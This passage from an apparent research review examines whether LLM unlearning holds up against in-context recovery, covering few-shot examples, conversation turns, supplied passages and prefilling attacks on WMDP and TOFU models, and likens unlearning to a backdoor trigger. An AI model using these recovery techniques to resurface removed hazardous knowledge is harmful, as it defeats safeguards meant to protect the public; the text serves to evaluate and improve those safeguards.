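None of these experiments measured how recovery changes with the length of the context when its relevance is fixed. The two Harry Potter summaries differ in content as well as length, and the algorithm hints get longer as they reveal more. For the invented author Marit Oyelaran, a better series of prompts would start with her name, add true but irrelevant facts to vary the length, and separately add facts that come closer to her father's job, such as the family's home on a rocky headland. A model never trained on facts about her would also need to answer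 after every step, as a control for guessing.

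## How many examples or earlier turns does it take?

When worked examples help at all, five are often enough. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found that five solved biology questions brought Llama models unlearned with NPO and UNDIAL almost back to the original model's score, and that five more added very little. Other unlearned models recovered much less, and some did worse with examples than without. Part of the gain is often unrelated to the removed subject, since five questions about sociology or law can raise a biology score.

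There is less evidence on earlier turns of a conversation. The main experiment always used five turns, so it can't show whether one or two would be enough.

### What an example can do

A worked example shows the answer format and sometimes supplies a fact. It also indicates the subject, which may lead the model to use what it learned about that subject in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as priming the model to select the right background knowledge.

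Researchers can separate these effects by varying the subject and format of the examples independently. If five sociology questions raise a biology score, the model must have either used knowledge it wasn't showing before or become better at guessing.

Indicating the subject can also make recovery harder. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, left the subject's name out of their test prompts because including it made models more likely to refuse. The name may trigger the suppression that unlearning trained into the model.

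### Five earlier turns

Pan and Wang tested how a conversation affects a model's answer to the question that follows it. They used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-Beta unlearn WMDP's biology material. They ran gradient ascent and NPO in three versions: alone, with ordinary training on a retain set, and with a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions on that set.

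Before each test question, a simulated user asked the model five other questions, one at a time. After each answer, the user confirmed it if it was correct and gave the right answer if it wasn't. The researchers scored only the final question. They counted whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so refusing or rambling couldn't lower its score.

The five earlier questions came from WMDP's biology set or from the sociology part of MMLU. Each set was used both as multiple choice and as open questions without the options. For comparison, Pan and Wang ran a few-shot version that showed the model five questions with correct answers already filled in, using the same five for every test question.

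The table gives accuracy in per cent. In each pair, the first figure is for the conversation and the second for the few-shot examples. The gradient ascent and NPO rows show the versions with the drift penalty.

| Model and method | Question only | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, open | Sociology, multiple choice | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.9 / 73.8 | 73.1 / 74.3 | 69.0 / 69.1 | 70.5 / 71.3 |
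| Llama, gradient ascent | 26.5 | 31.0 / 34.7 | 31.1 / 29.1 | 31.2 / 32.1 | 30.6 / 29.4 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.8 | 33.0 / 37.6 | 32.4 / 26.4 | 33.4 / 33.6 | 30.6 / 28.6 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 / 24.7 | 24.7 / 24.7 | 28.6 / 28.4 | 28.0 / 27.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5 | 66.2 / 65.8 | 66.0 / 65.4 | 63.7 / 62.4 | 62.3 / 61.5 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 25.1 | 33.6 / 34.6 | 24.7 / 24.9 | 31.3 / 32.4 | 25.6 / 24.7 |
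| Zephyr, NPO | 25.0 | 35.0 / 34.5 | 24.8 / 24.8 | 26.1 / 27.1 | 24.7 / 24.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 25.3 / 26.2 | 26.5 / 26.0 | 29.9 / 31.3 | 30.0 / 30.9 |

Matching the test's multiple-choice format mattered a great deal. On Zephyr, five open questions about biology, the tested subject, did almost nothing for the gradient ascent and NPO models. Five multiple-choice questions about sociology raised the gradient ascent model's score by 7 points, most of the gain from multiple-choice biology questions. On Llama, multiple-choice sociology questions produced about two-thirds of the gain from biology ones. The exception was Zephyr's NPO model, which needed both the right format and the right subject. Multiple-choice sociology questions gave it only about a fifth of the gain from biology ones.

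The subject and format of the conversation mattered less on Llama. Five turns on either subject, in either format, raised the scores in the table by 4 to 8 points after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO.

When the earlier questions were multiple-choice biology questions, the few-shot examples restored more knowledge than the conversation did in 11 of the 12 gradient ascent and NPO models. The average difference was 3.5 points on Llama and about 1 point on Zephyr. One likely reason is that an unlearned model gets most of the five questions wrong and its wrong answers stay in the conversation, while the few-shot prompt contains only correct answers. With open questions, the conversation usually worked better on Llama.

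In the best result, Zephyr's NPO model with retain-set training rose from 24.9 to 37.9 per cent, which closes only about a third of the gap to the original. The five examples can't have supplied many answers, because they were the same for roughly 1,270 test questions.

It's less clear that the models recovered biology in particular. Gradient ascent and NPO had badly damaged their general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU fell from 57.4 to 28.4 per cent after NPO with the drift penalty. Five multiple-choice sociology examples raised it to 37.4, a gain of 9 points, slightly more than the 8 points the same examples added in biology. Unlearning had apparently made the model worse at multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the examples partly repaired that. Some biology was probably still in the weights, hidden by the general damage. But better test-taking could also explain part of the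 rise in the biology score, since many WMDP biology questions can be guessed from their answer options.

By contrast, sociology examples changed RMU's biology score by about a point, and biology examples lowered it. With biology examples in the prompt, Llama's RMU model scored exactly 24.67 per cent in all four conditions, and several of the Zephyr NPO models got the same score. The simplest explanation is that these models chose the same answer letter for every question.

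The damage also spread to other subjects. After five multiple-choice biology examples, the Llama model unlearned with RMU fell from 55.2 to 23.0 per cent on MMLU, while sociology examples raised it to 61.1. A user who began a conversation with a few biology questions could therefore get useless answers about history. RMU resists recovery here, but a model never trained on dangerous biology wouldn't fail this way when the topic came up.

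Pan and Wang repeated the experiment with WMDP's cybersecurity questions and found a similar pattern. Five multiple-choice examples on cybersecurity raised Llama's plain NPO model from 27.1 to 33.8 per cent. This closed nearly half the gap to the original model's 41.4, though the gap was much smaller than in the earlier experiment. After plain gradient ascent, the model scored higher with sociology examples (28.6) than with cybersecurity examples (27.0).

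Pan and Wang also varied the learning rate used for unlearning. Higher rates reduced the biology knowledge that came back after a conversation, but they also reduced the improvement on MMLU. They take this as a sign that the models had become rigid rather than lost the knowledge.

### Answers in the wrong form

Picking the most probable letter avoids a problem in studies that score the text a model writes. In those studies, a model can fail by not writing a letter at all, so examples can raise its score just by showing it the expected format.

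In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave WMDP biology questions to a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU. Only about 40 per cent of its answers were in a valid form, and about 40 per cent of the valid answers were correct. The original model answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

If every invalid answer counts as wrong, the RMU model scores 0.4 × 40, or 16 per cent. Suppose a prompt gets it to choose a letter every time, and it guesses at random wherever it previously gave an invalid answer. Its score would rise to 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25, or 31 per cent, without the model recovering any knowledge.

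Jang and colleagues also checked whether the invalid answers hid real knowledge by looking at which letter the model gave the highest probability. That letter was correct on 39 per cent of the questions with a valid answer and on 25 per cent of the others, which is exactly the rate expected by chance. The invalid answers therefore don't seem to have hidden knowledge. More probably, RMU disrupted some questions less than others, and the model could still answer the less disrupted ones in the right form.

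ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains a model to avoid the words that it associates with expertise in the removed subject. About 90 per cent of the ELM model's answers were valid but only about 30 per cent were correct, so badly formatted answers explained little of its low accuracy.

Doshi and Stickland scored written answers, and their results show how much this matters. They tested RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model close to its original behaviour on other text. They tried to remove the two WMDP subjects and also biology in general, using Wikipedia articles for the latter and testing its removal with the biology-related parts of MMLU. Their few-shot prompts contained five answered MMLU questions on an unrelated subject.

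For each unlearned model, they report the prompt that raised the score most. A prompt with five examples worked best in five of twelve cases, shown below in per cent. The share of questions answered is approximate because it is calculated by dividing the overall score by the accuracy among answered questions.

| Removed subject, model and method | Subject of the five examples | Score | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
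|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology, Zephyr, LLMU | High-school physics | 7.4 → 25.9 | 16 → 48 | 47 → 54 |
| General biology, Llama, LLMU | College chemistry | 11.7 → 39.6 | 20 → 62 | 57 → 64 |
| General biology, Llama, RMU | Jurisprudence | 13.6 → 37.6 | 40 → 89 | 34 → 42 |
| WMDP biology, Llama, RMU | Elementary mathematics | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 30 → 30 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, Zephyr, RMU | Professional law | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 40 → 37 |

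The scores doubled or tripled mainly because the models answered two or three times as many questions. Their accuracy on the questions they answered changed much less.

The result is still good evidence of surviving knowledge for LLMU. With the chemistry examples, the Llama model answered 62 per cent of the biology questions and got 64 per cent of those right, not far below the original model's 70 per cent. It evidently knew a lot of biology and, without them, had mostly failed to answer. The evidence is weak for RMU on WMDP biology. The model got 30 per cent of its answers right with or without the examples, so most of the extra points could be lucky guesses, and its final score of 21.3 per cent is below what blind guessing would give.

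The reported gains are also somewhat higher than an ordinary user should expect, because Doshi and Stickland tried examples from 17 subjects and report the best subject for each model. A user would have no reason to think that questions about jurisprudence would help with biology.

Differences in scoring probably explain most of the apparent conflict over RMU. Examples roughly doubled its score when a missing answer counted as wrong, but had almost no effect when Pan and Wang took the most probable letter as the answer.

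### From five examples to ten

Sondej and colleagues tested unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with zero, five or ten examples in the prompt. The examples were solved WMDP biology questions that weren't among the 95 test questions. The researchers tuned every unlearning method to resist five examples as well as possible, and stopped unlearning once a model's predictions on ordinary text had moved a small, fixed distance from the original model's. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how much probability the model gives to the right answer.

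| Method | Llama: 0 examples | 5 | 10 | Qwen: 0 examples | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 | 0.102 | 0.163 | 0.222 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.246 |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.055 | 0.101 | 0.223 |
| Gradient difference | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.170 | 0.094 | 0.228 |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.155 |
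| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.215 | 0.097 | 0.222 |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

On Llama, the first five examples added about 0.37 to the scores of the NPO and UNDIAL models, and the next five added 0.03. The original model gained 0.02 from the first five and 0.03 from the next five, so the second five helped the unlearned models no more than they helped the original. The first five may have worked largely by restoring the answer format. But the recovered scores are about twice what picking letters at random would give, so much of the biology must still have been in the weights.

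The Qwen results are much harder to interpret. The original Qwen model more than doubled its score with ten examples, although it had nothing to relearn, and three of the unlearned models outscored it with no examples. Most of the unlearned models ended up close to the original at about 0.22, roughly the score from guessing a letter. These scores seem to measure how readily a model answers in the expected form more than its knowledge of biology.

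RepSelect, the researchers' own method, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout. That is probably lower than a never-trained model would score, since such a model could copy the format and guess.

Examples can bring back a behaviour as well as a fact. On Llama, RMU had reduced the probability of harmful replies about animal abuse to 0.004. Adding five harmful exchanges to the prompt raised it to 0.178, compared with 0.200 for the original model given the same examples. These examples demonstrate the unwanted behaviour, so the model may simply have copied it.

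The Llama models needed at most five examples and may have needed fewer, since Sondej and colleagues didn't test smaller numbers. A single example may be too few, because the one-example probes in *RWKU* weren't among its most effective prompts.

Some models may need more than five examples. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) varied the number of examples for five unlearning methods on WMDP biology. ELM's score generally rose as they added examples, but dipped slightly at the highest numbers. Scores for the other four methods, including RMU and NPO, stayed flat.

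The choice of examples strongly affected ELM's score on Zephyr, which rose from 26.6 per cent to 39.7 with examples from WMDP itself, 47.1 with harmless questions on closely related biology, and 55.8 with high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. The original model scored 65.9 without examples. The examples furthest from the dangerous material worked best, which fits the idea that reminders of the removed subject trigger suppression. On Llama, ELM's score rose only from 33.2 to 39.1 per cent at best, and examples from WMDP lowered it.

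Most of the other models dropped to about 25 per cent when given examples. The Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO fell from 45.6 to about 27 per cent, which made its unlearning look far more thorough.

Jang and colleagues found that five examples were not effective at recovering knowledge. They studied eight unlearning methods but mention RMU and ELM in particular for this test, so the finding is less certain for the other six. The ELM result seems to conflict with the recovery that Diamant and colleagues saw on Zephyr. This may be because Jang and colleagues used only five examples and took them from WMDP, the least effective source in Diamant and colleagues' later study.

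A method's name doesn't reliably predict how many examples it can withstand. NPO models recovered almost completely on Llama in tests by Sondej and colleagues, by about a third of the gap at best in Pan and Wang's biology tests, and not at all in tests by Diamant and colleagues. The three groups used different NPO settings and scoring methods. Adding examples wouldn't necessarily reveal more surviving knowledge. The 16 examples that O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models may have helped mainly with test-taking.

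### Relearning from a tutor

*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) seems at first to show a model relearning a subject through conversation. Song, Guo and Lin wanted a simulated beginner that people could practise teaching. They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python and made Mistral-7B-Instruct unlearn between 10 and 50 per cent of the questions on 16 concepts. The original model got about 85 per cent of held-out questions on those concepts right. After unlearning, the score was about 75 per cent at the lowest level of unlearning and less than 50 per cent at the two highest.

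A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then coached the student, correcting its mistakes and explaining the concepts. In one case, the student had answered that a Python command for linking two error messages was meant to hide the first one from attackers. After coaching, it chose the right answer and explained it correctly.

But this also took fine-tuning. When the student fell short, Song and colleagues used the dialogue and the coach's feedback to fine-tune it, then asked the same question again. This is relearning by fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it how much the student would have recovered if the explanations had only been in its prompt.

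The coached models improved at every level of unlearning. The one that had unlearned 10 per cent of the questions began to recover within the first few rounds, but those that had unlearned 30 or 50 per cent went through long stretches with little progress. Those rounds included training, so they can't be converted into a number of conversational turns. Song and colleagues could test conversation alone by leaving the weights fixed, keeping the coach's explanation in the prompt and asking a different question about the same concept. Varying the number of exchanges before that question would also show how recovery depends on that number, which Pan and Wang kept at five.

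## Why does the same context restore knowledge after one method and not after another?

Unlearning methods interfere at different points between the prompt and the answer. Gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL train a model to give the removed answers a lower probability. RMU and circuit breaking train it to garble its internal representation of text on the removed subject, including any helpful passage in the prompt. A passage or hint should therefore do little for an RMU model, while a model unlearned with one of the first three methods should still be able to copy from the passage.

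Experiments support the prediction about RMU but only partly support the other one. Heavy gradient ascent can destroy a model's ability to copy, and one forgotten word in an unrelated question can hurt an NPO model's performance more than an RMU model's.

### Copying and inference

Two explanations of in-context learning matter here, and the first is that the model copies from the prompt. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. When a model has to continue "Her father kept the", attention can find where similar words occurred in the prompt and raise the probability of the word that followed them, "lighthouse". The model can do this without having stored anything about Marit Oyelaran, the invented author.

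Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, describe the feed-forward part as a store of facts. In simplified form,

key = σ(W_in · h)

value = W_out · key

Here h is the vector for the current token, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. The key indicates which stored patterns the token matches, and the value adds the facts associated with those patterns.

If facts sat only in the feed-forward parts and copying happened only in attention, a method could remove the facts and leave copying alone. Fang and colleagues base their method on roughly this idea, changing only selected feed-forward weights. They report nearly complete removal on MUSE and WMDP, while general ability fell by 3.1 and 1.7 per cent. Those benchmarks don't show whether the model can still use a passage on the removed subject.

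The division isn't clean, though, because attention also helps a model recall stored facts. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, flattened a model's attention by raising a temperature, τ, in the formula that sets how much weight each earlier token gets:

weights = softmax(scores / (τ√d))

The scores measure how relevant each token is, d is the length of the vectors the model compares, and τ is 1 in an ordinary model. Suppose one token out of ten has a score of 5 after division by √d, and the others have 0. The relevant token gets 94 per cent of the weight when τ is 1, but 58 per cent when τ is 2. On TOFU, raising τ made the factual words in the answers much less probable but had far less effect on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". The model presumably has to single out an author's name to retrieve the right facts about them.

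Zare Zade and colleagues unlearn by training a model to imitate, on the forget set, a version of itself with flattened attention. Copying from the prompt also requires sharp attention, so a model unlearned this way may well struggle to use passages about the forgotten authors. An open-book test on TOFU would show whether it does.

The other explanation is inference. Training text covers countless subjects and formats, and a model has to work out from the prompt which of them it faces. In symbols,

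p(answer | prompt) = sum over k of p(answer | prompt, k) × p(k | prompt)

where each k is a possible reading of the situation, such as "a quiz with short, correct answers" or "a conversation with evasive replies". Unlearning could lower the score by damaging the facts, which changes the first factor, or by making the model misread the situation, which changes the second.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unlearned model has a 5 per cent chance of treating a question about Oyelaran as a quiz. It answers correctly 90 per cent of the time when it does and never when it doesn't, so it scores 4.5 per cent overall. If a few worked examples raise the chance of the quiz reading to 70 per cent, the score rises to 63 per cent. But if unlearning had damaged the facts themselves, so that the model was right only 10 per cent of the time even in a quiz, the same examples would raise the score only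 to 7 per cent.

Copying requires the answer to be in the prompt, so it can explain only supply. Inference can explain resurfacing, because it changes which stored knowledge the model uses. It could also explain why questions on sociology or law raised some unlearned models' biology scores.

### Lowering the probability of the answer

Write p(a | q) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer a after question q, and p₀(a | q) for the original model's probability. Gradient ascent minimises

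F(w) = average over the forget set of log p(a | q)

where w stands for the model's weights. If the answer about Oyelaran's father has a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1. At one in a million it is −13.8, and at one in a trillion −27.6. The loss has no lower limit, so training never reaches a point where the answer is forgotten enough.

The updates don't get smaller as training continues, either. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier, the gradient on an example stays about the same size after the model has stopped predicting the correct label. They also prove that in logistic regression, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps. They attribute the collapse into gibberish to this constant drift.

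It may also explain why copying breaks down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a passage multiplies the odds of the word "lighthouse" by 10,000 in every model.

| Model | Odds of "lighthouse", question only | Odds with the passage | Probability with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on Oyelaran | 1 to 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Unlearned a little too far | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
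| Unlearned much too far | 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |

An unlearned model that matched the never-trained one would use the passage equally well. Making the answer less likely than it is in the never-trained model adds nothing to forgetting under the strict definition, but it offsets the help the passage gives. The calculation assumes that the penalty learned from the question alone applies in full when a passage comes first, which may be too pessimistic.

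For gradient ascent, the outcome depends mainly on when the developer stops training. After light training, the model should copy "lighthouse" from the passage. A hint that mentions Tromsø and historical mysteries could also bring the answer back, because the stored fact may be largely intact and the prompt differs from those the model learned to fail on. After heavy training, neither the passage nor the hint should help.

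NPO slows the drift. Its loss is

F(w) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p(a | q) / p₀(a | q))^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss compares the answer's probability with its value in the original model, and it can't fall below zero. If r is the ratio p(a | q) / p₀(a | q), NPO pushes on each example with the following strength relative to gradient ascent:

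W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1, so W is 1 and the two methods make updates of equal strength. As the answer becomes less likely, W shrinks towards zero. In the same logistic regression setting, the distance from the starting weights under the method that uses W grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

With β at 0.1, a common setting, W stays high until the answer has become much less likely. It is still 0.77 when the answer is 100 times less likely, and it reaches one half only when the answer is about 59,000 times less likely. These are probabilities for whole answers, so in a 20-token answer, the 59,000-fold drop only requires each token's probability to fall to about 58 per cent of its original value.

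An NPO model should therefore often copy correctly from the passage, since training eases off before the correct answer becomes too unlikely for the passage to restore. Hints and examples should also work fairly well, and on Llama, five biology examples brought one NPO model almost back to the original model's score. When an NPO model does fail, its answers should still be fluent. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain term produced sentences that followed the right pattern but contained the wrong names. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts. Such a model could read that Oyelaran's father kept the lighthouse and still answer, in a well-formed sentence, that he was a schoolteacher.

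UNDIAL gives training a fixed place to stop. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For each token x_t of the forget text, UNDIAL takes the original model's logits, z₀, and lowers the one for that token:

p_adj = softmax(z₀ − γ · e(x_t))

Here e(x_t) is a vector with a 1 in the position of the unwanted token and 0 everywhere else, and γ sets the strength of unlearning. The training loss is

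F(w) = average over the forget text of the sum over t of H(p_adj, p)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the model's prediction p equals the target p_adj.

Subtracting γ from a token's logit divides the token's odds by e^γ. If the original model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 95 per cent, a γ of 3 lowers it to about 49 per cent, and a γ of 10 lowers it to less than 0.1 per cent. The other words' probabilities stay in the same proportions, so if "schoolteacher" was three times as likely as "baker" before, it still is.

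Dong and colleagues tested several values of the strength γ on a small GPT-Neo model that had memorised parts of its training text. The original model scored 0.202 on a measure of how much of that text it reproduced. The score fell to 0.111 with γ at 3, to 0.019 at 10 and to 0.013 at 30. Raising γ from 10 to 30 had little effect because the target already gave the unwanted tokens almost no probability.

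This predicts that an UNDIAL model should copy from a passage fairly well, because training lowers the answer's probability by only a limited amount. The effect of a hint depends on γ. A hint that multiplies the odds of "lighthouse" by five would raise its probability from 49 to 83 per cent after mild unlearning, but only to about 0.4 per cent after unlearning with a γ of 10.

In one example from Peng and colleagues, the methods fail very differently on the same prompt. They asked how an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, brings Kuwait into his French writing, and included a passage that mentions Middle Eastern culture and his childhood in Kuwait City.

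- UNDIAL's answer followed the passage closely and was correct.
- NPO's began with a phrase from the passage, then drifted into inventions such as "the quality of his Gulf-Fieber".
- Gradient difference also picked up phrases from the passage, but broke them up with stray line breaks.
- Gradient ascent repeated one character, and RMU repeated the syllable "den".
- DPO answered with the single word "patrie", French for homeland.

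The NPO and gradient difference models could evidently still copy something from the passage but failed to turn it into an answer. The RMU model's output shows no trace of the passage. This is only one question, but the pattern is what we would expect from the mechanisms.

Peng and colleagues measured these failures but didn't test their causes. They suggest that UNDIAL does well because it trains towards new targets instead of penalising the old answers. It may also do well because it forgets less, since its closed-book scores stayed above those of a model retrained without the authors. On Gemma, the NPO model got only about half as many answers right as the UNDIAL model without the passage, yet used the passage almost equally well. Raising γ until UNDIAL matched NPO's closed-book score would make the comparison fairer.

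NPO's penalty may suppress an answer in any prompt where the model would otherwise be likely to give it. Gradient difference may also corrupt the model's internal representations of the forgotten words. The loss specifies neither effect, since it only measures the probability of an answer after a question. Whether the damage spreads depends on which weights change to lower that probability.

Unlearning on TOFU may also train models not to copy from the prompt, because TOFU's answers tend to repeat the question. For example, the answer to a question about an author born on a certain date in Accra repeats the date and city before giving the name. Gradient ascent and NPO penalise the whole answer, and UNDIAL lowers the probability of every word in it, including words the model could have copied from the question. Dong and colleagues propose a variant of UNDIAL that adjusts only nouns and named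 entities, but these still include names and places from the question. Restricting the loss to words that don't appear in the question would test whether penalising copied words matters.

### Garbling the passage itself

RMU works on activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token as text passes through its layers. Write h(x) for the activations that the model in training produces on text x at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) for the original model's. RMU minimises

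average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. u is a random direction fixed throughout training, c sets how far the activations should go in that direction, and α sets the weight given to retention. The developer measures the loss at one layer, so training can reduce it by changing that layer and earlier ones, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* measured the loss at the seventh layer, set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and trained the fifth through seventh layers.

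RMU gives every token of forget text the same target vector, c·u. If training succeeded completely, "lighthouse" and "pharmacy" would have identical vectors at the seventh layer whenever they appeared in text about Oyelaran, and later layers couldn't distinguish the two words to copy the right one. RMU therefore removes the information later layers need to copy an answer from the prompt, as well as the cue for recalling it.

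*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords and compares it to a step function, because once a hazardous concept appears, the model distorts its activations for all later tokens in the prompt. This fits Pan and Wang's finding that a few biology questions at the start of a prompt reduced an RMU model to chance on general knowledge. Putting the question before the passage wouldn't help, since the answer comes after both.

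So an RMU model should produce nonsense when given the passage. The hint should do no better, because it also names Oyelaran and Tromsø. Peng and colleagues report that RMU models answered a closed-book question about Al-Kuwaiti's name with a fluent sentence containing an invented name in one case and a jumble in another. With a passage that stated the name, the output was just repeated words such as "demon". The passage didn't help, and it may have made the output worse by adding more forgotten text.

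A better test of the trigger would describe the author without naming her, for example as a mystery writer from an Arctic port. The settings above leave every layer after the seventh unchanged, so facts stored in those layers should still be there. If the description didn't activate the trigger, the later layers might retrieve them. It's unclear from the RMU loss whether a description would avoid the trigger, since it could resemble the forget text closely enough to cause the same distortion.

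Circuit breaking also acts on activations, but has a different target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed it to stop harmful outputs. They say that it could also block private or copyrighted material. Its loss on the unwanted text is

L_s = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the new activations and the original ones. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The max stops training from turning them any further. On the text to keep, the loss is the distance between new and old activations, L_r = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖. Training minimises

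α(1 − t/2T) × L_s + α(t/2T) × L_r

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α is a constant. At the start, only the unwanted text counts. By the end, both terms count equally.

Zou and colleagues argue that RMU's fixed random direction is unnecessary, and that choosing how far to push the vectors takes a lot of tuning. The more relevant difference for relearning from a prompt is that circuit breaking turns each vector away from its own original direction instead of sending them all the same way, so the vectors for "lighthouse" and "pharmacy" could remain distinguishable. Later layers would still process these vectors poorly, because they were trained on the original directions.

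A circuit-broken model should therefore fail when given the passage about the lighthouse, though perhaps less completely than an RMU model. It should also fail when given the hint if the hint's wording resembles the text that the developer trained on. O'Brien and colleagues' biology models fit the first prediction, since adding circuit breaking made them less likely to answer correctly from an abstract that contained the answer.

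Zou and colleagues have some evidence that supplied text triggers the mechanism. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful reply for the model to continue. This worked 84.9 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only 3.3 per cent after circuit breaking. The training data was probably well suited to this attack, because it included harmful replies with the user's requests removed, which taught the model to break off on the reply text itself. The test measured whether the model complied, so it doesn't show what would happen to a removed fact.

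### One forgotten word in a harmless question

The spelling puzzle about "Challenger" showed that forgetting a word can worsen a model's answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten subject. Larger tests of this kind help compare the methods.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, took ordinary multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's biology papers. They left out questions with "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The original Zephyr model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by 28 per cent, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with adversarial training added fell below guessing in every category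 tested.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* repeated the test on Zephyr with more methods. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent. Adaptive RMU adjusts the size of its target to each text. The retain term compares the model's predictions with the original model's, using either squared error or KL divergence.

| Method | Ordinary questions | One wrong option replaced |
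|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| NPO, squared-error retain term | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO, KL retain term | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| DPO, squared-error retain term | 53.5 | 24.9 |
| DPO, KL retain term | 53.7 | 40.8 |
| SimNPO, squared-error retain term | 55.9 | 31.2 |
| SimNPO, KL retain term | 55.9 | 33.3 |

On average, the word lowered accuracy by 23 per cent for RMU and its variants, and by 43 per cent for the methods based on NPO and DPO. One would expect the opposite if NPO only affected a model's output.

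When "SARS-CoV-2" replaced a wrong option, accuracy after NPO with the KL retain term fell by almost half, so the word must have disrupted how the model processed the rest of the question. If NPO had only made the model less likely to say "SARS-CoV-2", accuracy should have risen, because the model would have had one fewer wrong option it was likely to choose.

The forget set may explain part of the difference. On WMDP, the forget text consists of research papers, so training teaches the model to predict badly throughout text that contains virology terms. On TOFU, it consists of short answers to specific questions, and the damage may be more limited to those answers. NPO's fairly good reading scores come from TOFU, so an NPO model might not be able to read a virology paper after unlearning on WMDP.

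How a model responds to a document also depends on the retain term and the method's settings, so the method's name alone is a poor guide. Changing the retain term moved NPO's score by 14 points and DPO's by 16, in opposite directions. For RMU, accuracy with the inserted word tended to fall as c increased, which may be why this RMU model held up better than the one Thaker and colleagues tested.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* offers an explanation for both families by comparing unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger word sets off. During unlearning, the model learns to associate forget-set words with disrupted activations, so those words later disrupt its response to any prompt that contains them. On this view, the knowledge is still in the model after unlearning but is hidden behind a trigger.

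The researchers measured the change in activations when a forgotten word enters a harmless question, and found that it looked roughly like random noise centred on zero. This is direct evidence that context can disturb an unlearned model internally. Their argument that NPO works in the same way as RMU is less secure. It rests on an approximation for small random shifts in the activations:

expected loss ≈ original loss + (μ/2) × tr(H)

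Here μ is the variance of the noise, and tr(H) is the total curvature of the loss, which they assume is positive. Adding noise therefore raises the loss. But a method could also raise the loss by lowering an answer's probability in the model's last layer and leaving the rest of its processing alone, so the derivation doesn't show that every method that raises the loss does so by adding noise. The approximation is also a poor fit for RMU, which moves activations a long way in one fixed direction. The table supports the claim about NPO better than the derivation does.

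Gradient ascent did surprisingly well in a different test. Thaker and colleagues put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten authors got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model trained to prefer refusals often refused to answer either, and its score on the retained question fell sharply. The gradient ascent model's score on that question hardly changed, although it started lower.

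They ran gradient ascent for only one pass over the forget set, whereas Peng and colleagues ran 20 passes and found that the model could barely use a passage afterward. Different results are expected, because gradient ascent has no stopping point and does more damage the longer it runs. But the number of passes can't be the full explanation, since the similar test in *BLUR* did find a clear drop for gradient ascent with a retain term.

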